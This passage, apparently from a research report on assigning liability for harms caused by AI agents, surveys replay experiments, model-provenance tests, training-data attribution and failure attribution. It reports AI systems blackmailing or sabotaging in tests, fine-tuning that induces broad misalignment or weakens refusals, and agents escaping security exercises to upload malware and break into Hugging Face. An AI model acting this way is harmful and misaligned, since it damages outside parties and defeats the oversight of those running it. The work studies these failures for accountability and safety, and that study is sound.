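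The effect of changing the harness can also be small. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) tested three harnesses with two models on 50 tasks, for a total of 300 trials. Pass rates differed by no more than eight points, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from chance, although 50 tasks are too few to rule out moderate differences. The harnesses did differ in how much text they processed per solved task, with a fortyfold range. Each harness also tended to fail in its own way, whichever model it ran. If that holds more widely, the kind of mistake an agent makes could help identify which layer caused it.

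Changing the model inside a fixed harness also affects performance. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, compares published scores and finds that one harness solved 49.0% of its programming tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with the later Claude Opus 4. For GPT-4o, reported scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness. These figures do not support a general rule that either the developer or the harness builder contributes more.

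*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) may be the harness study most relevant to liability, because it measures whether agents follow rules. It tested four models on banking conduct rules in five harnesses, with 156 cases for each combination of model and harness. With the same weights, one model made 10 errors (93.6% correct) in a harness with an added reviewer and 28 errors (82.1% correct) in one where it could reach the bank's policy only through search. Another model's results hardly changed between harnesses.

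The harnesses' average scores across all four models ranged from 87.3% to 92.1%, which hides most of this variation. A test of whether the harness effect differs between models gave a p-value of 0.07, meaning that differences at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the effect were the same for every model. The study therefore treats the evidence as suggestive. If the effect does differ between models, a bank cannot judge how safe its harness is from another bank's results with the same harness and a different model.

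### The weights

To measure what a fine-tuner contributed, researchers compare a model before and after fine-tuning, using the same questions and settings. The best-known result is that fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misaligned well beyond that task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as praise for AI domination of humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave essentially none.

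In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the requests explained that the user wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. The broad change did not appear, so the effect depended on the requests as well as the code. An inspector who looked only at the code could not have told the harmful training set from the harmless one.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals directly. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) found that training on a very small number of harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers from under 2% to almost 90%. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened refusals, but less. The second finding is closer to the pharmacy example, where the fine-tuner wanted a more obliging business assistant and had no interest in dangerous doses. Both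 models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The training in both experiments was far below the European Commission's one-third compute criterion.

Emergent misalignment also affects some questions much more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the original model's internal activity, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well the fine-tuned model would score on particular questions. This complicates any division of fault between a developer and a fine-tuner. In a before-and-after comparison, the whole change is attributed to the fine-tuner, but which questions are affected seems to depend partly on the developer's model. Applying the same fine-tuning to several base models would help to separate the two contributions.

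Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule for one narrow task. They did not find strong runs that learned the task equally well while staying better aligned in general. A fine-tuner might cite this result to argue that a more careful schedule would not have helped. It would be a weaker defense against the criticism that the fine-tuner should have tested the finished model or chosen other examples.

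### How far a developer's training carries over

A developer may defend itself by showing that it trained its model to behave safely. The strength of this defense depends on whether the training still works in a customer's product, which may be very different from the training examples.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic, mostly on older models. Their tests put a model in fictional situations where it could advance its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of runs on average. The researchers then trained copies of it on different data and repeated the tests:

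| Further training | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of a model declining similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also reasons about ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 1% |
| Conversations that advise a user about an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

The last set was the least similar to the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. It needed only 3 million tokens, against about 85 million for the larger set of temptations. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which a model rewrote the advice to fit Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

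Training on cases like the test also made misbehaviour harder to detect, because it improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A good score on a known test is therefore weak evidence that the developer took care, unless the test differs from the training cases.

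In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of an Anthropic research team, that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carried over well and some did not, and they picked the best of many versions of their data. They also caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that other companies may get different results.

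When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. This had been enough for chatbots, but the researchers largely blame it for the models' misconduct as agents. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the training produced a small but significant improvement, even though the model never needed the tools. A developer could therefore truthfully show that its model questions dangerous doses in conversation, but the same model might still place the order once a pharmacy connects it to an ordering system.

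Even the developer may not know which part of its training caused a behaviour. After several of its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises, Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the faulty reasoning and found no single root cause. It did find that adding more alignment training reduced such reasoning on a new test. Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs in a simulation of that incident, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models differ from Mythos 5 in many ways, so this comparison measures the developer's whole contribution, not the effect of one training decision.

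### Instructions and permissions

The deployer's layers are easier to test, since changing a sentence in a prompt requires no training. Even very small edits can matter. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was considerably more likely to sabotage research when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude. Deployers often rename a model to suit their brand, and few would think of this as a safety decision.

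Anthropic's investigation of the security exercises applied a similar method to real events. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open, and Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The investigators restarted the model from points in the original record and changed one item each time. One change was a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model never stopped without a reminder. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, in 55% when one further step came in between, and in 40% when three did.

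The reminder was a user message, so the percentages do not apply directly to system prompts. But a system prompt normally comes at the beginning, and an agent may take hundreds of steps after it. If instructions generally become less effective as more steps follow them, a rule about doses in the pharmacy's system prompt would protect patients less than the same rule repeated just before each order.

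Mythos 5's behavior also depended on how clearly a fact was presented. Hints that the internet was real, such as genuine security certificates, made the model more likely to mention the possibility but did not significantly change its actions. Telling the model unambiguously, in one line, that the internet was real stopped every upload by the original route, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated alternative.

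The investigators also tested another, unreleased model that had attacked outside systems after its assigned target shut down. They added a command that let the model end the task without penalty if it believed the environment had failed. The model gave up within four steps in every replay that started when it discovered its target was gone. It gave up within ten steps in 40% of replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real. Deployers can easily overlook that a model has no way to stop an exercise, but it is easy for them to add one.

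Removing a tool is a less informative experiment because the result can be trivial. Without an ordering tool, the pharmacy's model cannot order anything, so the test would show that the pharmacy could have prevented all 20 harmful orders. Few courts would regard a system that cannot place orders as the careful alternative. A fairer test would compare the unlimited tool with one that rejects orders above a set dose. It would also show how many legitimate orders the limit blocks.

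In Anthropic's incidents, a change to any one of several layers could have prevented the same event. The company believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also found that the filters it supplies with a released model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A well-placed reminder stopped Mythos 5 in most replays, and newer weights more than halved the rate of harm in the simulation.

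### From average effects to one past harm

All these experiments measure how often something happens, but a lawsuit concerns a single event. This matters because a language model can respond differently each time it faces the same situation. The unreleased model in Anthropic's investigation eventually recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When the investigators restarted it from that moment, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays. Someone who read only the original log might have concluded that the model would reliably stop in that situation.

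Results also vary when a whole exercise is repeated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. If the chance of such actions was the same in each run, it could plausibly have been between about 11% and 35%.

Testers need far more runs to measure effects on rare harms. In the pharmacy example (20 harmful orders per 10,000 conversations compared with 11), a tester would need about 30,000 conversations with each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the developer's effect at the usual 5% significance level. Replaying only the request that led to the overdose would take much less testing, but it would show the developer's effect only for that request.

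Even exact harm rates leave some doubt about whether a safer model would have prevented the harm in a particular case. Suppose that, as in Anthropic's simulation, the old model causes harm in 80 of 100 runs of a scenario and a safer one in 30. If all 30 of the safer model's failures fall in runs where the old model also caused harm, the swap would have prevented 50 of the 80 harmful runs, or 62.5%. If 20 of those failures fall instead in the 20 runs where the old model did no harm, the swap would have prevented 70 of the 80, or 87.5%. The chance that the safer model would have avoided the harm in a randomly chosen harmful run is therefore between 62.5% and 87.5%, and more runs would not narrow this range. This chance also doesn't show that the developer was careless, since the safer model may not have existed at the time.

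Replaying the actual event seems to avoid relying on averages, provided the replay is accurate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved the state of the environment at 24 points, restored it and compared what followed with the original run. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original, and at a 20% failure rate, 20 did. Repeated restorations matched one another exactly, so comparing only those would not have revealed the error. The runs diverged because the saved state omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, every run matched the original.

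This test used a fixed script in place of a language model, and replaying a real agent is probably harder. The final scores were the same despite the divergences, so their practical effect is uncertain. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that exact replay may be unavailable for models that run on a provider's machines. They recommend that anyone who blames a failure on an earlier event also report how closely an unedited replay matches the original.

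The rule for counting a replay as proof also matters. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a step in an agent's work counts as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. If a rerun succeeds 10% of the time by luck, five replacements that have no effect would still produce at least one success about 41% of the time, and the rule would wrongly count the step as responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the whole range of outcomes before and after a change. Its method correctly identified the causes that Shah had planted in artificial examples, which is an easier test than a real accident with unknown causes.

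A replay also requires the model that was involved. In the pharmacy example, anyone who kept a copy of the published base model can still run it, and the pharmacy should still have the fine-tuned version unless someone deleted it. If the developer had offered the model only through an API and later retired it, the patient's experts would depend on the developer to preserve the old version and let them use it. Anthropic could investigate its own incidents because it had both the models and the records.

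The fall from 80% to 30% between Anthropic's models suggests that a newer model is a poor substitute. It may also have learned about the event from its training data. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose initial training took place before their test scenarios were published. An expert who tests a current model on a widely reported accident would have to rule out that it behaves well only because it was trained on the reports.

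## Technical methods for tracing a harm to its source

Investigators can replay an event only if they know which model was running, what instructions it had and what happened before the harm. Companies may dispute each of these. In the pharmacy example, the fine-tuner might claim that it trained its model from scratch, or the pharmacy might say that an outside contractor removed the pharmacist's review. Forensic methods can help establish where a model came from, which training produced a behaviour, who changed a setting and which step of a run went wrong, but none of them measures what a party could have prevented.

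### Comparing the outputs of two models

A provenance test is a statistical test of whether one model descends from another. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents one for testers who can only send prompts and read the answers. It relies on the fact that a fine-tuned model usually still answers much as its parent does.

Suppose that the fine-tuner denies having used the developer's base model. An expert could check as follows, with invented counts:

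1. The expert draws 1,000 short random prompts, leaving out any like "To be or not to", which almost every model would complete in the same way.
2. The expert gives each prompt to both models and compares the first token of each answer. The two models agree on 52% of the prompts.
3. The expert gives the same prompts to three control models, which resemble the base model but are certainly not ancestors of the fine-tuned one. They agree with the fine-tuned model on 41%, 38% and 35% of the prompts.
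4. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the base model agrees with the fine-tuned model no more often than the control does. A z-test, which compares two proportions, gives a p-value of less than one in a million for the closest control.
5. Running three tests creates three chances of a false alarm, so the expert tightens the thresholds. To keep the overall error level at 5%, the smallest p-value must be no more than 1.67%, the next no more than 2.5% and the largest no more than 5%. All three pass, and the expert concludes that the fine-tuned model descends from the base model.

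If one control had agreed on 50% of the prompts, its p-value would have been about 19%, and the test would not have established descent.

The 5% level covers only errors from the random choice of prompts. It is not the probability that the fine-tuner is telling the truth. The test can also err when two medical models from different companies agree unusually often because they were trained on similar texts, or when badly chosen controls make an ordinary resemblance look suspicious. Nikolić and colleagues could measure such errors only by experiment, using more than 600 public models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the positive findings were correct, and the test found 80–90% of the real descendants. With more prompts, it found more descendants but also produced more false alarms, because it began to detect faint similarities between unrelated models. With only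 four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the positive findings were correct on the more varied of the two test collections.

Later researchers got very different results from the same test. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, ran it on 160 real parent–child pairs and 2,400 false ones. It missed 14 of the real pairs and accepted one false pair. But when Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, set the threshold to allow 1% false positives, the test detected only 19 of 98 related pairs. They attribute much of this to a mismatch in prompt format, since they gave many base models plain text and many of the descendants a chat template. With plain text throughout, the test ranked related pairs above unrelated ones slightly more reliably than their own method did. An expert who can reach a model only through a finished product cannot choose the prompt format, so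 the poor result with mismatched formats may be more relevant to a lawsuit.

Their own method, Stemma, uses 40 multiple-choice questions on which the source model consistently gives the same wrong answer and an unrelated model rarely does. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, and scholars have long used them to work out which manuscript a scribe copied. Stemma detected 86 of the 98 related pairs at the same false-positive rate. When the researchers added role-play prompts, document retrieval and other features of real deployments, it detected 93.5% of related pairs. The tester needs the source model's token probabilities but only text from the suspect model.

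Stemma does not protect against a company that deliberately changes its model's answers to such questions. A 1% false-positive rate is also less reassuring when someone screens many models. If one model in 1,000 is a descendant, the test will also flag about ten that are not. Zhang, Safronov and Martin advise against attributing a model on the basis of a Stemma score alone.

### Comparing weights and training records

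Tests on weights can give stronger evidence. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test the null hypothesis that two models were trained from independent random starting weights. Their main test uses the hidden units, the small processing elements within a layer. Shuffling these units together with their connections does not change the model's answers. The tester makes many shuffled copies of one model and checks whether the original order lines up with the other model better than the shuffled orders do. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order, but if the models are unrelated, the original order has no advantage and would line up better than all of 99 shuffled copies only 1% of the time.

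Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs from a set of 21 models. Tests based on the alignment of hidden units gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of the models was Llemma, whose makers trained it on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2, or 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. That exceeds the European Commission's one-third criterion for counting as a new provider, so a fine-tuner can do enough training to take on a provider's duties and still leave clear evidence of where its model came from.

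Anyone can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't affect the model's performance. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that realigns the units first. It gives no exact p-values, but it separated related from unrelated pairs in their experiments, even after they had retrained individual layers from scratch. It could also trace parts of a model, matching the layers of Llama 3.2-3B to those of the larger Llama 3.1-8B from which they came. Other weight-based methods are less robust. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a comparison of such fingerprints, reports clear drops in two older similarity measures for some heavily fine-tuned models.

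A developer that cannot obtain a suspect model's weights may be able to use its own training records to test whether that model was derived from its own. Language models tend to memorize examples from late in training better than earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to the developer's later examples. If the developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model's predictions would match that order only by chance, so the test gives exact p-values. Across more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. A variant can work from a few hundred tokens of text alone, but the developer must first repeat the last part of its model's training on reshuffled data. Both versions require the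 developer's training records, so an injured patient could not run them without the developer's help.

### Which model came first

Most of these comparisons are symmetrical. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that the test by Nikolić and colleagues can show that two models are related but not which is the parent. If two firms accuse each other of copying, resolving the dispute requires a different method.

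Li and colleagues use a third model from the same family, a "witness", to decide which of two models is the parent. Separate fine-tuning runs usually move a parent's weights in different directions. If two runs change the weights by equal amounts in perpendicular directions, the parent and its two children form a triangle with a 90° angle at the parent and 45° at each child. The test compares the angles at the two disputed models and picks the one with the wider angle as the parent. It was right in 95.3% of decisions on 176 models, although the correct answers came from publishers' declarations about their own models. The method needs the weights of all three models, and it can fail if the two children changed in similar ways. If the changes are equal in size, it picks the wrong model once the angle at the parent falls below 60°.

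A model can also have several ancestors, for instance if someone made it by merging two others. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a method that returns a set of candidates guaranteed, at a chosen confidence level, to include every true ancestor.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is harder to trace because the student's weights may never have come from the teacher. Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a test that works if the teacher's text carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. In an experiment with 1,200 distilled models, the test detected 45% at a p-value of 0.001 or less, while an earlier method detected 1.3%. At the looser threshold of 0.05, it detected at least 96% of each teacher's students. In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) describe a test that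 needs no watermark. They train some comparison models on the teacher's reasoning and others without it, then see which group the suspect model resembles. The test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, but the study was preliminary and used only one teacher.

Proof that the pharmacy's model was built from another model would not show that it inherited its weak caution about doses, because the fine-tuner could have introduced that weakness.

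### From a behaviour to its training examples

Training-data attribution tries to identify the examples that led a model to behave in a certain way. The best-known method, influence functions, estimates what would happen if the developer removed one example and trained the model again. It is a kind of but-for test for training data, without the cost of retraining. For a measurable behaviour φ and a training set of *n* examples, the usual approximation is

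change in φ after removing example *z* ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here ∇L(*z*) describes how the example affects the weights during training, and ∇φ describes how the behaviour responds to small changes in the weights. H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines an example's influence more generally, as how much the behaviour changes when the example counts for more or less in training.

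In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start with a text the model has produced, adjust the model slightly to make that text more or less likely, and measure which training examples become easier or harder to predict. Their method did better than earlier ones on measures of influence, but they still call the general problem open. Like influence functions, it requires the model's weights and the training examples. For the base model in the pharmacy case, the developer may be the only party with both.

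A high score is also limited evidence, because the high-scoring example may not have the property under investigation. *Under the Influence* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations on pretraining data for not checking this. If the expert is looking for the source of the model's willingness to order dangerous doses, the top-scoring documents might encourage high doses, or they might only mention the same drug or have the layout of an order form.

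Influence scores do not always predict what happens when someone changes the training data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that recent studies of language models have found only a weak match between the scores and the effects of removing or reweighting examples. Different methods can also point to different examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim and omit negative results from others. Influence scores therefore seem best suited to finding suspicious examples. An expert would have to retrain the model without those examples to confirm that they mattered, which is feasible for a small fine-tune but extremely expensive for a large base model.

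### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An expert with the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned model can look for what fine-tuning changed, even without the training examples. This is called model diffing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes two approaches. Watch the Weights subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and extracts the main directions of change in each layer. The Activation Difference Lens compares the two models' internal activity, translates the differences into words, and strengthens them to show what the model then writes. A language model uses this material to describe what the fine-tuning was for.

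*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives the main reason for optimism in its title. Researchers have tested the activation method on models trained to believe false facts, avoid certain words or become broadly misaligned. The pharmacy's fine-tuner used ordinary business examples, which may leave a less distinctive trace. It is also hard to tell whether Watch the Weights or the Activation Difference Lens is more accurate, because researchers scored them differently. They measured how often Watch the Weights flagged individual inputs that triggered hidden behaviour, but used another language model to grade the descriptions from the Activation Difference Lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* concludes that these scores are not comparable.

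The comparison tool can create apparent differences. Some researchers train a crosscoder, a program that breaks the activity of both models into a shared list of features, and look for features that only one model uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses a small artificial test in which the true features were known. A pattern that researchers had interpreted as a difference between models appeared or vanished depending on the size of the feature list and the number of true features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes changing the data and the model in separate stages as a partial remedy for a related problem. If a feature appears once researchers give the tool the new data, before they give it the new model, fine-tuning probably did not produce that feature.

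A clear difference between the developer's model and the fine-tuned model would show what the fine-tuner changed, but not that the fine-tuner created an ability from nothing. Research cited in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* suggests that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has. In the pharmacy example, the comparison might show that fine-tuning weakened a feature associated with caution, but it could not establish how strong that feature should have been in the developer's model.

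### Records of who changed what

Questions about prompts, tools and checks are easier to answer if the companies kept records. The main kinds of record establish different facts:

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request log | When a request arrived, which account sent it and which model version answered | Who configured the system |
| Versioned system prompt | Which account changed which words, and when | Whether a particular request used that version |
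| Tool-call record | Which tool the model called, when, with what values and with what result | Why the model made the call |
| Signed record | Which key signed the record, and whether its contents have changed since | Whether the record was accurate when signed |
| Agent identifier | Which agent acted and who registered it | Who shaped the agent's behaviour |

Only the version history shows who changed what and when. The other records show what the system did, or make the evidence more trustworthy. A company can also keep a version history for tool permissions, harness code and approval rules, which may matter more than the prompt.

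Investigators usually need to combine several records. Suppose the pharmacy's configuration history shows that one employee's account deleted the approval rule at 09:14 on 3 March, creating version 41. The request log shows that version 41 handled the apparently fatal request at 14:02 on 20 March, and the tool-call record contains the dose but no approval. Together, these entries connect the deletion to the order. If the request log did not include the version number, investigators would have to infer it from the times, and they could be wrong if some servers were still running version 40. If employees shared an administrator account, the history would not identify who deleted the rule. Similarly, a model's name does not identify which weights were used if the developer keeps the same name when the weights change.

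A digital signature makes later tampering detectable. Software reduces a record to a short code, called a hash, and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record still produces the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry also contains the hash of the previous one, so hiding a change to an old entry requires recomputing every later hash. The company that holds the key could still rebuild the whole chain undetected, unless it had regularly given copies of the latest hash to an outsider. Signatures also can't reveal an event the company never recorded, or show that an entry was true when it was signed.

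If the pharmacy's agent attaches a verifiable identifier to each order, the supplier can tell which business registered the agent. This is useful when many agents contact the same service, but the identifier would be the same whether an error came from the developer's weights, the fine-tuner's examples or the pharmacy's prompt.

The available records also limit what an auditor can check. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares audits before, during and after a run. Before a run, the auditor has only the declared configuration and can check whether an agent has more permissions than it needs. On 1,187 configurations, flagging every permission as excessive gave an F1 score of 0.601 (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of problems found, and 1 is perfect). Fixed rules scored 0.654, and a language model scored 0.695 on nearly the same configurations. A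 configuration file on its own is therefore weak evidence that a permission was excessive. Zhao and colleagues add that a permission an agent did not use in one run may still be necessary in another.

### Finding the faulty step

A complete log can contain more than 100 steps by several AI agents and take a long time to read. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether language models can identify the agent responsible for a failure and the step with the decisive error. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which agents take turns. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts.

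Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and resolved these cases by discussion. In 2025, the best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% in identifying the step.

Scores have since improved. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, reported the best step scores on Who&When as of October 2026. The benchmark has two parts, one from a system that people designed and one from systems that an algorithm assembled:

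| Method | Agent, human-designed | Step, human-designed | Agent, algorithm-built | Step, algorithm-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| One model reads the whole log | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

A method from Liao and colleagues has a slightly higher agent score on the algorithm-built systems, 68.8%. It starts from the visible failure and traces back which steps supplied the information behind it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed. The method does not rerun the system to check these judgments, although Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that blaming an earlier step requires an executed test. The main results use GPT-4o, an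 old model, and may understate what current models can do. However, three newer open-weight models did worse with the same method.

Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is much easier than finding the step where it went wrong. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o identified the agent in 59.8% of the logs from the human-designed system but the step in only 6.9%, and it often named the right agent for the wrong reason. Even step scores may overstate a method's ability if the decisive errors tend to occur at similar positions in the logs, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) measures how much better a method does than a guess based on position alone.

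Scores are higher on some other tests. *ASCon* (2026) reports 81.6% for identifying the agent at fault and 63.9% for identifying the step, on a different collection of coding, mathematics and agent tasks. A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted a known error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, so the labels do not depend on expert opinion. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution as nearly saturated on the benchmark's single-agent runs. But artificial errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. When Zhao and colleagues planted faults in real runs, a simple check for traces of their editing detected one type of fault perfectly.

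The benchmark also simplifies the question by labelling only the earliest decisive error in each failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several reasonable explanations and proposes a benchmark that accepts more than one. Choosing the earliest decisive error is convenient for debugging, but the law has no general rule that the first party to make a mistake bears the loss.

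A bigger difficulty for liability is that the "responsible agent" is a piece of software, not a company. In the algorithm-built part of Who&When, every agent ran on GPT-4o, so blaming a different agent would not change which developer had supplied the model. The mistake at a given step might come from the weights, the agent's instructions or the tool it used, and separating these would require an experiment that changes one of them at a time. A method that uses only the log of a run can select only steps in that run. In the pharmacy example, it might pick the step where the model placed the order, but it could not pick the deletion of the pharmacist's review 17 days earlier.

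## Who held which controls in deployed systems and reported incidents

In the pharmacy example, only the pharmacy could have deleted the pharmacist's review, because it ran the ordering system. An investigator could work that out from how the three companies did business, before reading any logs. Developers supply AI models in a few common ways, and each gives the parties a different set of controls:

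| Who can usually... | Model used through an API | Fine-tuning hosted by the developer | Downloadable weights | Finished agent product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the weights | Developer | Customer picks the examples, developer runs the training | Anyone with a copy | Developer of the underlying model |
| Set the system prompt | Customer, within the developer's rules | Customer, within the developer's rules | Whoever runs the copy | Product vendor; customers can often add instructions |
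| Grant tools | Customer | Customer | Whoever runs the copy | Vendor chooses the tools on offer; customer connects accounts and approves actions |
| Read logs | Customer, and the developer for a limited time | Customer and developer, which also receives the training examples | Whoever runs the copy | Vendor; customer sees what the vendor displays |
| Stop the system | Customer or developer | Customer or developer | Whoever runs the copy | Customer, vendor or the model's developer |

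Contracts can change who holds many of these controls. According to its API documentation in 2025, OpenAI normally kept abuse-monitoring records for up to 30 days, and approved customers could have their content excluded from them. A developer that agrees to this exclusion can still close the customer's account, but it is much less able to detect abuse that would justify doing so.

With hosted fine-tuning, the developer can test the finished model. In 2025, OpenAI's fine-tuning guide described automated safety tests, and customers could not use a model that failed them. If the fine-tuner in the pharmacy example had used hosted fine-tuning, the developer might have noticed that the model had lost its caution about doses, provided its tests covered medicines. With downloadable weights, the developer has mainly legal remedies. Under the Llama 3 licence, Meta can end the licence of a user who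 breaks the terms. The user must then delete the model, and Meta can sue a user who refuses.

While investigating a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, switched from commercial APIs to a model with downloadable weights. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attacker's commands with leading models through the APIs, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, and none of the attack data left its systems.

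OpenAI's models turned out to have carried out the break-in. OpenAI's technical report on the incident also describes how the company divides control over Codex, its finished programming agent. OpenAI writes a system prompt that encourages the agent to stay within bounds. It also recommends an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks tool calls that need extra permission, then blocks risky ones or asks the user. Leaving this mode off is a customer's decision about control, and a record of the customer's settings could prove that it was off.

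### The accountability horizon

To use the table, an investigator has to know which companies were involved. This can be difficult because companies see little beyond their immediate partners, a limit that *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the accountability horizon. The pharmacy knows the fine-tuner and can probably find out which base model it used. The developer may not know that the fine-tuner or the pharmacy exists.

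Asking the next firm in the supply chain may not help much. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, find that AI supply chains often grow with little documentation or disclosure of who depends on whom, and that they lack the modularity and redundancy that would make a failure easy to isolate and correct. Companies increasingly train one model on another's outputs. These outputs usually carry no mark of the model that produced them, so a fault could pass between two companies that have no contract with each other.

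*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* tries to reconstruct the links between organisations from public sources. The study started with 36 large model providers and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. It found about 9,700 organisations, but only about 4,500 of them appear in three or more entries. Coverage is densest around the large providers, and private deals are missing.

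Each entry in the dataset describes a relationship in one sentence and links to the source. An injured person could use it to find out which companies to ask for evidence. The dataset is much less likely to show who could edit a system prompt or read the logs, because companies usually decide this in unpublished contracts.

### OpenAI's controls in July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in is a simpler case in one respect, because OpenAI held almost every control in the table. OpenAI was running its models as agents on a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well they could attack software. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model that it did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents left the test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a software service that OpenAI hosted there, and some then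 broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's report gives a fairly detailed account of who controlled what:

- OpenAI trained both models. Its later review found that training had rewarded some of the habits behind the incident, such as probing the surrounding system when a task could not be solved as intended.
- It left out the system prompts, automatic review and cybersecurity filters that it uses in products, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.
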